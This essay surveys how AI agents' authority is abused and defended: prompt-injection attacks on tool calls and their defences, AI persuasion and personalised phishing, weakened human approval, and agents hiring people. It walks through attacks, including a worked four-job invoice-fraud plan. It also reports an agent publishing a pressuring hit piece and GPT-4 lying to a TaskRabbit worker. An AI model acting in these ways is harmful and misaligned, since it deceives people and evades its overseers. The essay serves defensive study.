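In separate tests, the second framing produced attempts in an average of 60% of trials for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 leading ones. All these figures count attempts in a sandbox, where no real payment or secret could leave. One author wrote the attacks, and each lasted a single turn, so the results are better evidence of the effect of framing than of how often an attack would succeed against a deployed agent.

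### Checking each call

One response is to assume that a model will sometimes output a tool call that an attacker wants, and to check every call before it runs. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes these checks from capability gating, which means deciding which tools an agent has. "Capability" here means a tool available to the agent, not an unforgeable reference. Giving an agent a refund tool doesn't settle whether it may send a particular amount to a particular account.

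Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three common toolkits for building agents to see what happens between the model's call and the tool's execution. LangChain and its companion LangGraph find the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and runs it with the model's arguments. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company, has a list of allowed actions and a restricted key, but it forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies. Developers can add a check on the argument values, but none of the toolkits has one by default. The audit covered particular versions and did not include Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

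In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that replaced the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic built, refused the same call. It is an ordinary program with no model in it, and it compares each call with a policy that the operator writes and the model cannot change. It allows a call only if:

- the policy lists the tool;
- any restricted argument, such as an account, has a value on an approved list;
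- any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling;
- an idempotency key, which lets a service recognise a repeated request, accompanies any call for which the policy requires one.

ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error. The key addresses repeated payment of the same invoice, a fault that the payment program in the previous section might have had.

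Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 ways around these checks, such as substituting look-alike letters in an account name, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. The same tests had shown that an earlier version accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount, because a simple comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked for 40 rounds, receiving the reason for each refusal, and ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised calls. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test, but ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct real work.

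ScopeGate's protection does not depend on why the model emitted the call, so it also covers a model that someone tampered with during training. The protection applies only to tools behind the gate and depends entirely on the operator's list. An operator can easily list approved payout accounts, but it is harder to list everyone an assistant may ever need to send mail to.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) comes closer to Hardy's remedy by issuing a capability for each approved call. The agent proposes a call and declares a purpose from a fixed list. If a policy engine outside the model approves the call, it signs a token that specifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool. In the example banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already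 hold a valid token for reading the balance.

The model supplies the declared purpose, so a hijacked agent can still declare "pay bill". AgentCap therefore also checks where sensitive arguments came from. The policy marks the user's request and selected data fields as trusted, and free text from outside as untrusted. The engine refuses a payment call if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, but can allow it if the user's request names the same recipient.

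Each agent also has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refusal or anomalous result. At the default settings, the agent loses write access after the second such event and all access after the third. An agent can pass on a token only in a weaker form, which is called attenuation. The child token covers the same action and resource, its budget and lifetime cannot be larger than the original's, and agents can pass it on fewer times.

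Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated tasks with planted injections, AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks). The last column gives the drop in the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
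| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o were only meant to produce a misleading reply, which involves no tool call. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or arrived through a field that the policy had left unlabelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao set their policies before the tests and did not revise them, so the same gaps remained when they tested GPT-5.4. The zeros for that model are therefore due partly to the model and not only to the gate.

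They also wrote the policies knowing the tools and user tasks in advance, which an administrator of a general-purpose assistant could not do. Progent, a rival system, has a model write its policies as the agent runs. With GPT-4o and no attack, Progent completed 68% of the AgentDojo tasks and AgentCap completed 78%. Progent often fell short because its policies blocked legitimate values that the model had not anticipated.

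Commercial agents often leave the decision to the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five of them in May and June 2026 and found that the products tended either to interrupt the user with frequent approval requests or to rely on a reviewing model that the user could neither inspect nor control much. People who face many approval requests tend to approve too much.

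The scope of an approval matters too. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes an agent that may send one message each time its user, Alice, approves a reply. If her approval covers any use of the sending tool, an injected call can run first, send her private data and use up the approval, so her reply is never sent. If it covers only the exact message, the approval gate blocks any injected call that would send something else.

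### Keeping the plan away from the data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tries to keep track of which text led to each tool call, information that an ordinary tool call lacks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model extracts items from that content, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies policies to those tags.

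Suppose a user asks an agent to message Bob about a meeting time, and Bob's address appears in a chat channel. The privileged model writes three steps: read the channel, have the quarantined model find the address, and send the message. An injected message in the channel cannot add a fourth step, because the model that wrote the program never sees it. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, much as the user in Hardy's example gave the compiler a harmful file name. The tag on the address records that it came from untrusted text, so a policy can refuse to send anything there. But the same policy would refuse Bob's real address, which came from the same channel.

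CaMeL guarantees that only the user's request and other trusted information determine the possible sequences of tool calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. CaMeL's interpreter also misses some indirect influences. For example, it may treat a value as trusted even though the program chose it based on an untrusted email.

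The design makes agents less useful, since the privileged model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no attacks, it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Many of the failures came from plans that would not have accomplished the task anyway, and a stronger planner would probably do better. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

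Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a system of three agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants, but had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, and its privileged model added the email to its plan. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model.

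On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect weak attacks more than a robust model. They ran CaMeL without policies on values, so the experiments tested it against injections that add steps but didn't test the tags.

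A simpler measure is to withdraw dangerous tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol gave a machine-checked proof that this works if the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores any of them. The injection then cannot make the agent disclose anything that the same plan would not have disclosed with a model that ignores injections.

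The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call, that the model's obedience follows a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker cannot see the timing of the agent's actions. It covers agents that follow a plan made beforehand, not those whose model chooses each call as it goes. An agent that must answer an email after reading it cannot use this protection, because it would lose the tool for sending.

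### Harmful calls that pass the checks

In the August 2026 thread that Nicol began, Miller called the confused deputy "one of many forms of excess authority bug", meaning a bug in which a participant has more authority than intended.

An agent can have excess authority without being a confused deputy. OpenCode can still edit files in its Plan mode, whether or not an outsider asks it to, and an agent with a broad GitHub token can damage the wrong repository by mistake. ScopeGate and AgentCap can limit such effects because they treat every call from the model as untrusted. CaMeL's separation of plan and data does not limit them, because it trusts the privileged model. If that model writes a harmful plan on its own, or because the user asks for one, the plan does not violate control-flow integrity, so only the policies on individual calls can stop it.

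The intended amount of disclosure may be too generous. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger doesn't request a meeting but emails a command to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. Dongol's criterion counts this as secure because the stranger could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine request. If the injection also made the agent send a private reset code, the criterion would count that as a leak. The criterion covers only what the injection adds to what Alice's rule already allowed, but the stranger gets her calendar in both cases. Dongol also sets aside injections that make an agent act without disclosing anything, such as an order to delete files.

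An agent can also cause harm by leaving out a call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and should isolate a compromised computer from the network. A plan that omits this step contains no forbidden call. Their extension of CaMeL checks the whole plan before it runs, and can require that certain steps occur or come in a certain order. It caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote to test such rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL's checks caught only one. The gap is unsurprising because they designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL could express. Still, an ordinary company would want several of these rules, including one that requires human approval before any drastic action.

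For a stranger, the most useful call the company's agent can make may be an ordinary email to Bob. His address would be on any approved list and would come from trusted instructions, and writing to him about invoices is a permitted purpose. A policy could bar outside content from the email, but the agent's job is to tell Bob about invoices that outsiders send. An invoice with a plausible story about an overdue payment could therefore reach Bob in the agent's own summary, even if the agent obeyed no hidden instruction and every check worked. If Bob believes the story and pays, he is the deputy, using his own authority to send money to an account that the stranger chose.

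## Persuading people who hold permissions

The agent uses one of its three permissions to email Bob. If Bob believes the email and pays the invoice, he supplies everything else the payment needs, including the login, the right to draw on the account and the bank's willingness to act on his instructions.

The email might work on Bob in different ways. It could be honest: the supplier really is about to stop deliveries, and the company would do well to pay early. It could deceive him, perhaps with an order number that doesn't exist. It could also put pressure on him by attaching a cost to refusal, such as a complaint to his manager. (An offer of money is another possibility, if the agent has any to spend.)

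Bishop and Snyder's graph represents all these emails the same way, because in each case the agent writes and Bob reads, but they call for different defences. If Bob looks up the order number in the company's records, he will catch the invented order, but this does nothing about the threatened complaint. If the agent's argument is sound but the company would rather have kept the cash for another month, there is no lie to catch, so an agent that never lies still has whatever authority it can get by being convincing.

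### Debaters, canvassers and a one-pound bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive several current models are compared with skilled human persuaders. The four preregistered experiments involved 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, a participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

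The human persuaders had advantages that people who write to an ordinary clerk do not have. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All shifts in the table are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, against the control group | Additional shift the AI produced |
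|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

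The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of its writing. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Bob would have the same difficulty if he had to tell an honest email from a deceptive one by reading it.

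In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The persuader was either the model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The model had no access to the bonuses, so it raised this money only by persuading people who had the right to give it.

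When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. This decline would matter to an agent that wanted Bob's lasting support, but an agent that wants him to approve a payment needs him to agree only once, for as long as it takes to click.

### Petitions

In a companion project, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The two experiments included 14,779 UK adults. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the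 share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures (16.2 points). A prompt that let the model mix all the techniques did best (23.7 points).

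The gain in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause but had not yet acted. If offices work the same way, an agent would have the most success with a clerk already inclined to pay. These results also weaken the debating experiments as evidence about Bob, since he could pay an invoice without changing any of his opinions.

### Phishing and a request to install an app

In phishing, the sender poses as someone the recipient trusts, usually to get them to click a link or type a password into a fake page. A recipient who types the password gives the sender a working permission, which the sender can then use without further help.

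*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) describes an early test on 101 people, in which 54% clicked on emails written entirely by AI. Emails by human experts also had a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 7,700 participants. Starting with only an email address, their system searched the web for personal information and wrote a tailored message. According to a summary by Phishing Tackle, which sells security training, the personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. That ratio alone doesn't show how dangerous the messages were, because a tripling could take clicks from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 30%.

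In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked at which personal details matter in phishing emails. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails at four levels of detail. With each added level, the odds that someone would choose to open the link rose by 28%, so the odds at the highest level were about twice those at the lowest. Details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to an email made people more suspicious.

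Participants were answering a survey and knew that every message was simulated phishing, so the study cannot show how many would have clicked at work. The comparison between levels is more useful. An outsider has to guess at Bob's colleagues and projects, whereas the company's agent reads about them in company email, so it would rarely get a detail wrong, and it writes from a company address.

The experiment that most resembles a request for access comes from research on romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, a person and an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. The volunteers believed that both were people. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partner persuaded 18%.

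With 22 people, those shares come to about ten installations for the AI and four for the human partners. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and professional scammers might have done better. Still, the volunteers who installed an app put it on their own phones because a contact they had known for a week asked them to.

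### Small requests and large ones

A sceptic can fairly object that none of this resembles handing over serious money or access. The £1 came from the researchers, and signing a petition takes a minute. Participants were also paid to take part, whereas Bob can delete an email unread. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the low stakes, and add that people who would never volunteer for such conversations may respond differently.

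The objection is right that nobody can work out from 21.3 pence or 19.7 points how often Bob would pay a false invoice. But it assumes that a request which matters a great deal to the company also feels large to the person who receives it. Bob would be spending his employer's money, and paying invoices is his job. To refuse, he might have to phone the supplier and explain a delay to his manager. Approving a payment is closer in effort to signing a petition than to giving away savings. However, Bob answers for his mistakes, unlike survey participants, and no experiment described here tested people with that kind of responsibility.

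There is good evidence that people can extract large sums from others by text message. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scam operations, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to do the work. These operations win a stranger's trust over weeks of texting, then steer them towards a fake investment. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish, translate or draft messages. But the operations leave the last stage, in which the victim sends the money, to senior staff, because insiders think it is too important to automate. This partly supports the sceptic, since people with a strong financial interest in automating persuasion trust AI to help build a relationship but not yet to get the victim to send money.

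Better evidence will be hard to get by experiment. Testing AI-written phishing emails on the people they target would raise substantial ethical concerns, so *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead compares how suspicious readers find AI-written and real phishing emails. Francia and colleagues chose a survey for similar reasons. Much of the evidence about large requests will probably have to come from incidents.

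### A refused contribution to Matplotlib

One incident from February 2026 involved pressure. An account named MJ Rathbun, which appeared to be an AI agent, proposed a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The change addressed an issue with the label "Good first issue", which projects use for tasks that suit newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

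The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and linked to it in the discussion. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent searched his past contributions and the internet for material. The post attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice and included invented details. He believes the aim was to shame him into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and the agent later published an apology.

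The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. The operator said that the agent ran its own GitHub account and blog with little supervision, and that they usually answered its questions with "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. A file describing the agent's personality contained instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to let anyone bully it.

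In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argues that reports of the case were too credulous.

The attack took the same route whoever chose to make it. The account could propose changes and publish posts, and Shambaugh could accept changes. An administrator reviewing the agent's permissions would probably have thought the blog harmless, but it was used to pressure the one person whose agreement the agent needed. Shambaugh calls the attack "ineffectual" but thinks the same thing would work today against the right person. His prediction is a guess about AI agents, though pressure on the maintainer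 of xz Utils, a compression tool, did help the attacker behind its 2024 backdoor gain his trust.

### Five hundred messages

An agent that one maintainer refuses can try another. Suppose that each person it contacts has a 1% chance of complying, that it contacts 500 people, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one complies is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{500} \approx 0.993$$

If an agent messaged all 500 people, five would comply on average, and at three cents a message this would cost about 15 dollars. Messaging 69 people would give it a better than even chance that at least one complies.

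The calculation applies only if any one of the 500 is enough. That may be true for an attacker who wants a login to any account in a large company, or who wants to get code into any of several hundred projects. It isn't true for payments from the company's account, which only Bob can make. Sending him 500 emails would not give the agent 500 independent chances, since he would remember the earlier ones.

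People also warn one another. Suppose that the agent writes to one person at a time, that each has a 10% chance of reporting the message, and that the first report stops the whole campaign. The agent then succeeds only if somebody complies before anybody reports. If $c$ is the chance that a person complies and $r$ the chance that they report, and the list of people is long, the chance of success is:

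$$\frac{c}{c + r} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.10} \approx 0.09$$

One report cuts the agent's chance of success from 99.3% to 9%, but only if the warning takes effect quickly. If 50 messages reach people first, the chance rises to about 39%, and if all 500 arrive at once, the warning comes too late to help.

Warnings also depend on people reporting what they see. In their survey, Francia and colleagues found that as messages became more personal, participants who would not have clicked became less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them. If personal detail raised compliance from 1% to 2% and cut reporting from 10% to 5%, for example, an agent messaging people one at a time would have a 29% chance of getting someone to comply before anyone reported it, up from 9%.

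Shared training breaks the independence differently. Suppose a company's training ensures that nobody falls for nine out of ten of the stories an attacker might tell, but each of the rest persuades 10% of those who hear it. The average rate of compliance is still 1%, but an agent that tells all 500 people the same story, picked at random, now has only about a 10% chance of any success. If it does succeed, about 50 people comply at once. The agent can recover much of its advantage by varying the story. Ten stories picked independently, each sent to 50 people, give it a chance of about 65%, and a language model can write ten stories as easily as one. Invented identities, which were used in the July 2026 attempt to place malicious code in an open-source project, can also make one sender look like several people who agree.

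Czybik's team advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to contain the damage, according to BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin institute where some of them work. One way is to require two people to approve any serious action. If the 500 people work in 250 fixed pairs, and both members of a pair have to comply, the agent's chance of success falls from 99.3% to about 2.5%. But it falls only to 96% if any two of the 500 can act together, and to 92% if the second member of each fixed pair simply signs whatever the first has signed.

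### The person who approves

A company might try to contain its agent by letting it prepare payments but requiring Bob to approve each one. Because the agent writes the requests Bob reads, this requirement limits the agent only to the extent that its messages cannot persuade him.

Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's frequent requests for permission to run a command or take a similar step. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human review look poor. The figure by itself is also weak evidence that users review carelessly, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer might approve nearly all of them.

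In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding project in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects.

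The experiment gave no argument for the dangerous command, so it measured inattention, and persuasion could only make people more likely to approve the command. An agent that decides when to ask for permission could also put an important request after fifty trivial ones. A long task produces the same sequence even if the agent doesn't intend it.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. People may pay more attention to questions that are rare and clearly call for judgement. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and those rejections don't show whether they would notice a dangerous one.

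Many users remove the approval step themselves. According to Anthropic, 62% have switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue".

The automated check, a classifier that examines each action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. When the safety company Apollo Research separately attacked it with artificial cases, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Like Bob, the classifier has no short rule for an analyst to read, so its error rate is not a bound either.

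A company that keeps Bob as its approver can reduce the agent's influence over what he sees. The experiments with debaters suggest restricting the agent to short messages, since the AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed, though it still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters did. Supplying facts was the weakest way to get signatures, so a length limit may do less to prevent actions than it did to prevent changes of opinion.

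A stricter design would show Bob only the supplier, the amount and the matching order, all taken from records that the agent cannot change. The agent could then no longer deceive him about those facts or argue with him. But a program could check an invoice against its order, and the company keeps a person in the role for invoices that the records don't settle, such as one for an urgent repair that nobody had time to order. For those, Bob needs an explanation, and often only the agent that handled the mail can write it.

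## Hiring and paying people and services

The agent's email convinces Bob to pay the invoice. An agent with a budget can also pay people to use their rights on its behalf, and then it only needs to convince them that they will be paid.

Permission to spend money is a general-purpose right. Permission to write to Bob reaches only Bob, and a token for one repository works only there, but an agent with 50 dollars to spend can get help from anyone who will do something for that amount. Whoever takes the job can also use their own permissions, such as a driving licence, a bank account or physical access to a building. A payment card would fill one cell in an access matrix, but in Bishop and Snyder's graph it would add a path from the agent to every person and company that takes payment, most of whom the analyst has never heard of.

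Companies usually control an agent's right to pay people and services by limiting the sum, as ScopeGate does when it refuses a payment above a ceiling. The ceiling limits how much the company can lose as a buyer, but not the effects of the work the agent buys.

### Four jobs under 50 dollars

Suppose the company lets its agent spend up to $50 on any one job, so that it can arrange couriers without asking. Then something, perhaps an instruction injected in a stranger's email, leads the agent to try to get a false invoice for $38,000 paid. Bob now phones to check any invoice he doesn't recognise. The agent posts four jobs on a hiring site, which adds an 18% fee.

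| Job | Cost with fee | What it adds to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Lay out an invoice and letterhead from supplied text | $47.20 | The invoice looks like a real supplier's |
| Answer a phone line for an afternoon, using a short script | $41.30 | Bob's call reaches a person who confirms the debt |
| Photograph pallets at a warehouse entrance | $35.40 | A picture passes as proof of delivery |
| Hand a letter to the company's receptionist | $29.50 | The reminder arrives on paper, from outside |

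Bob phones the number on the letter, hears that the payment is late, and pays. The agent has spent $153.40 and stayed within its limit. Bob used his own permission to pay the other $38,000 from the account, and the agent's spending limit doesn't apply to his payments.

A lower limit per job would mostly lead to smaller jobs. A limit on the total would help more, because it stops the agent from adding jobs, but a monthly budget of 200 dollars would have covered this plan. No figure separates harmless budgets from harmful ones, because the plan's cost depends on the price of errands and the damage depends on what Bob can pay.

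Someone who approved the jobs one at a time would probably pass all four, but someone who saw them together might wonder why an office agent needs a warehouse photo. A filter on such tasks would therefore have to consider the jobs in combination. This is hard because legitimate businesses split work too. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, relaying a CNBC report, describes Duckbill, a company that breaks software's requests into small pieces that people can do reliably. A hiring site can also check only the jobs posted there, and the agent could use two sites. In this case the better defence is for Bob to take the supplier's number from the company's own records, because then none of the four jobs helps.

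A budget also caps an agent's spending only if the agent has no other income. Primera Hora's *Las AI están buscando trabajo*, relaying a WIRED investigation, describes agents that write to strangers offering to work for pay. One, which goes by Zack Addy, claims to have made about 700 dollars from writing and research. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and WIRED could not find out who created the agent or whether someone had told it to look for work. But an agent that can earn money and keep it could pay for the four jobs without using the company's budget.

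### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known case of an AI hiring someone, a test of an early version of GPT-4, is less impressive than its reputation. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether it could gather resources and keep itself running. In one exercise, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

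A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which could not use a browser, but the model came up with the lie itself. The test is therefore evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a worker who had become suspicious, but not that it could find, hire and pay one unaided. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 also reported that the model was ineffective at acquiring resources and replicating by itself.

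### RentAHuman

Three years later, an agent can use the website without a researcher's help. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for agents to hire people, opened in early February 2026. An agent can connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, it can then search the profiles, publish a job, choose among the applicants and manage the payment. The listing states what proof the worker must send, such as a photo. A third party holds the client's money in escrow until the client approves the work. The fee in the example above is RentAHuman's.

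The site attracted far more workers than jobs. Kommersant's *ИИ устроился нанимателем* reported that, by the developer's count, more than 10,000 people and 17 agents signed up in the first 48 hours. Later in 2026, RentAHuman advertised 787,000 profiles but gave no figure for agents or completed jobs. Clubic saw more than 800,000 on the site's counter and points out that this figure doesn't show how many people have been paid.

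Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every listing they could see on 20 February and found 303. One listing can seek hundreds of workers, and together these had 12,049 openings, exactly the total number of "bounties" then shown on the home page. Workers had filled fewer than 3% of the openings. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job advertisements was probably also a count of openings, not listings.

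Software posted 99 of the 303 listings through MCP or a programming interface, and the rest came through the website. The busiest account using software posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests that nobody was typing them. A person may still have been directing the software, for example by writing a script.

Many of the early jobs publicized the site or whoever posted the job. Kommersant's examples include a dollar for following an agent's owner on X and 100 dollars for standing in a busy place with a sign announcing that an AI had paid for it. An editor it interviewed called the whole service a marketing stunt. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter took jobs there for two days and earned nothing. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked, sent proof, and was neither accepted nor paid.

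Some agents did hire people for practical tasks. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more, according to Semafor. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a system called GroundAssist that posted jobs for people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Workers sent their answers to an address where a program collected them, apparently with no person in between.

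By October 2026, AI agents were still a minority of the employers on the site set up for them to hire people. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reports that co-founder Alexander Liteplo said most listings come from people who run or use agents. That month, a man in Budapest earned 70 dollars for holding up a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but his client was Peter Weiler, a human artist, and the job was part of an artwork. Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (2026) calls the site's success symbolic for now.

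In its 31 May sample, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) identified 779 listings that advertised a real task, all but one from RentAHuman. The platform's labels attribute 676 of them to humans and 72 to agents or bots. Of the listings with an agent label, 75.0% required the worker to do something in the physical world, compared with 44.7% of those with a human label. This is consistent with agents hiring people mainly for what software cannot do.

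The evidence for that difference is weak, however, because the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and a few posters who wanted research fieldwork could account for the gap. YeckehZaare treats the comparison as a hypothesis. The labels are also unreliable. In February, the platform's records had described the client as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that software had posted, so workers could not tell from the label whether an agent was the employer.

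### Who is guilty

The four workers in the invoice plan each did an ordinary job and had no reason to suspect fraud. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) asks how English criminal law would treat people in their position. His example is a planned attack on a sporting event, in which different people buy fertiliser, rent storage space, buy tickets and run other errands. Each errand is legal, and nobody who does one knows about the others.

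Under the long-standing English doctrine of innocent agency, someone who commits the physical act of a crime without the knowledge that would make it criminal is not guilty, and the law treats whoever used them as the perpetrator. In an old case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware of the poison, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder and did not convict her. If the planner is an AI agent, the doctrine places responsibility on something that is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind.

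Krook works through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the agent's developer and the hired worker would be liable. The agent never is. His findings for the other three are:

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user deliberately orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, through negligence | Depends on knowledge |
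| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give the instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
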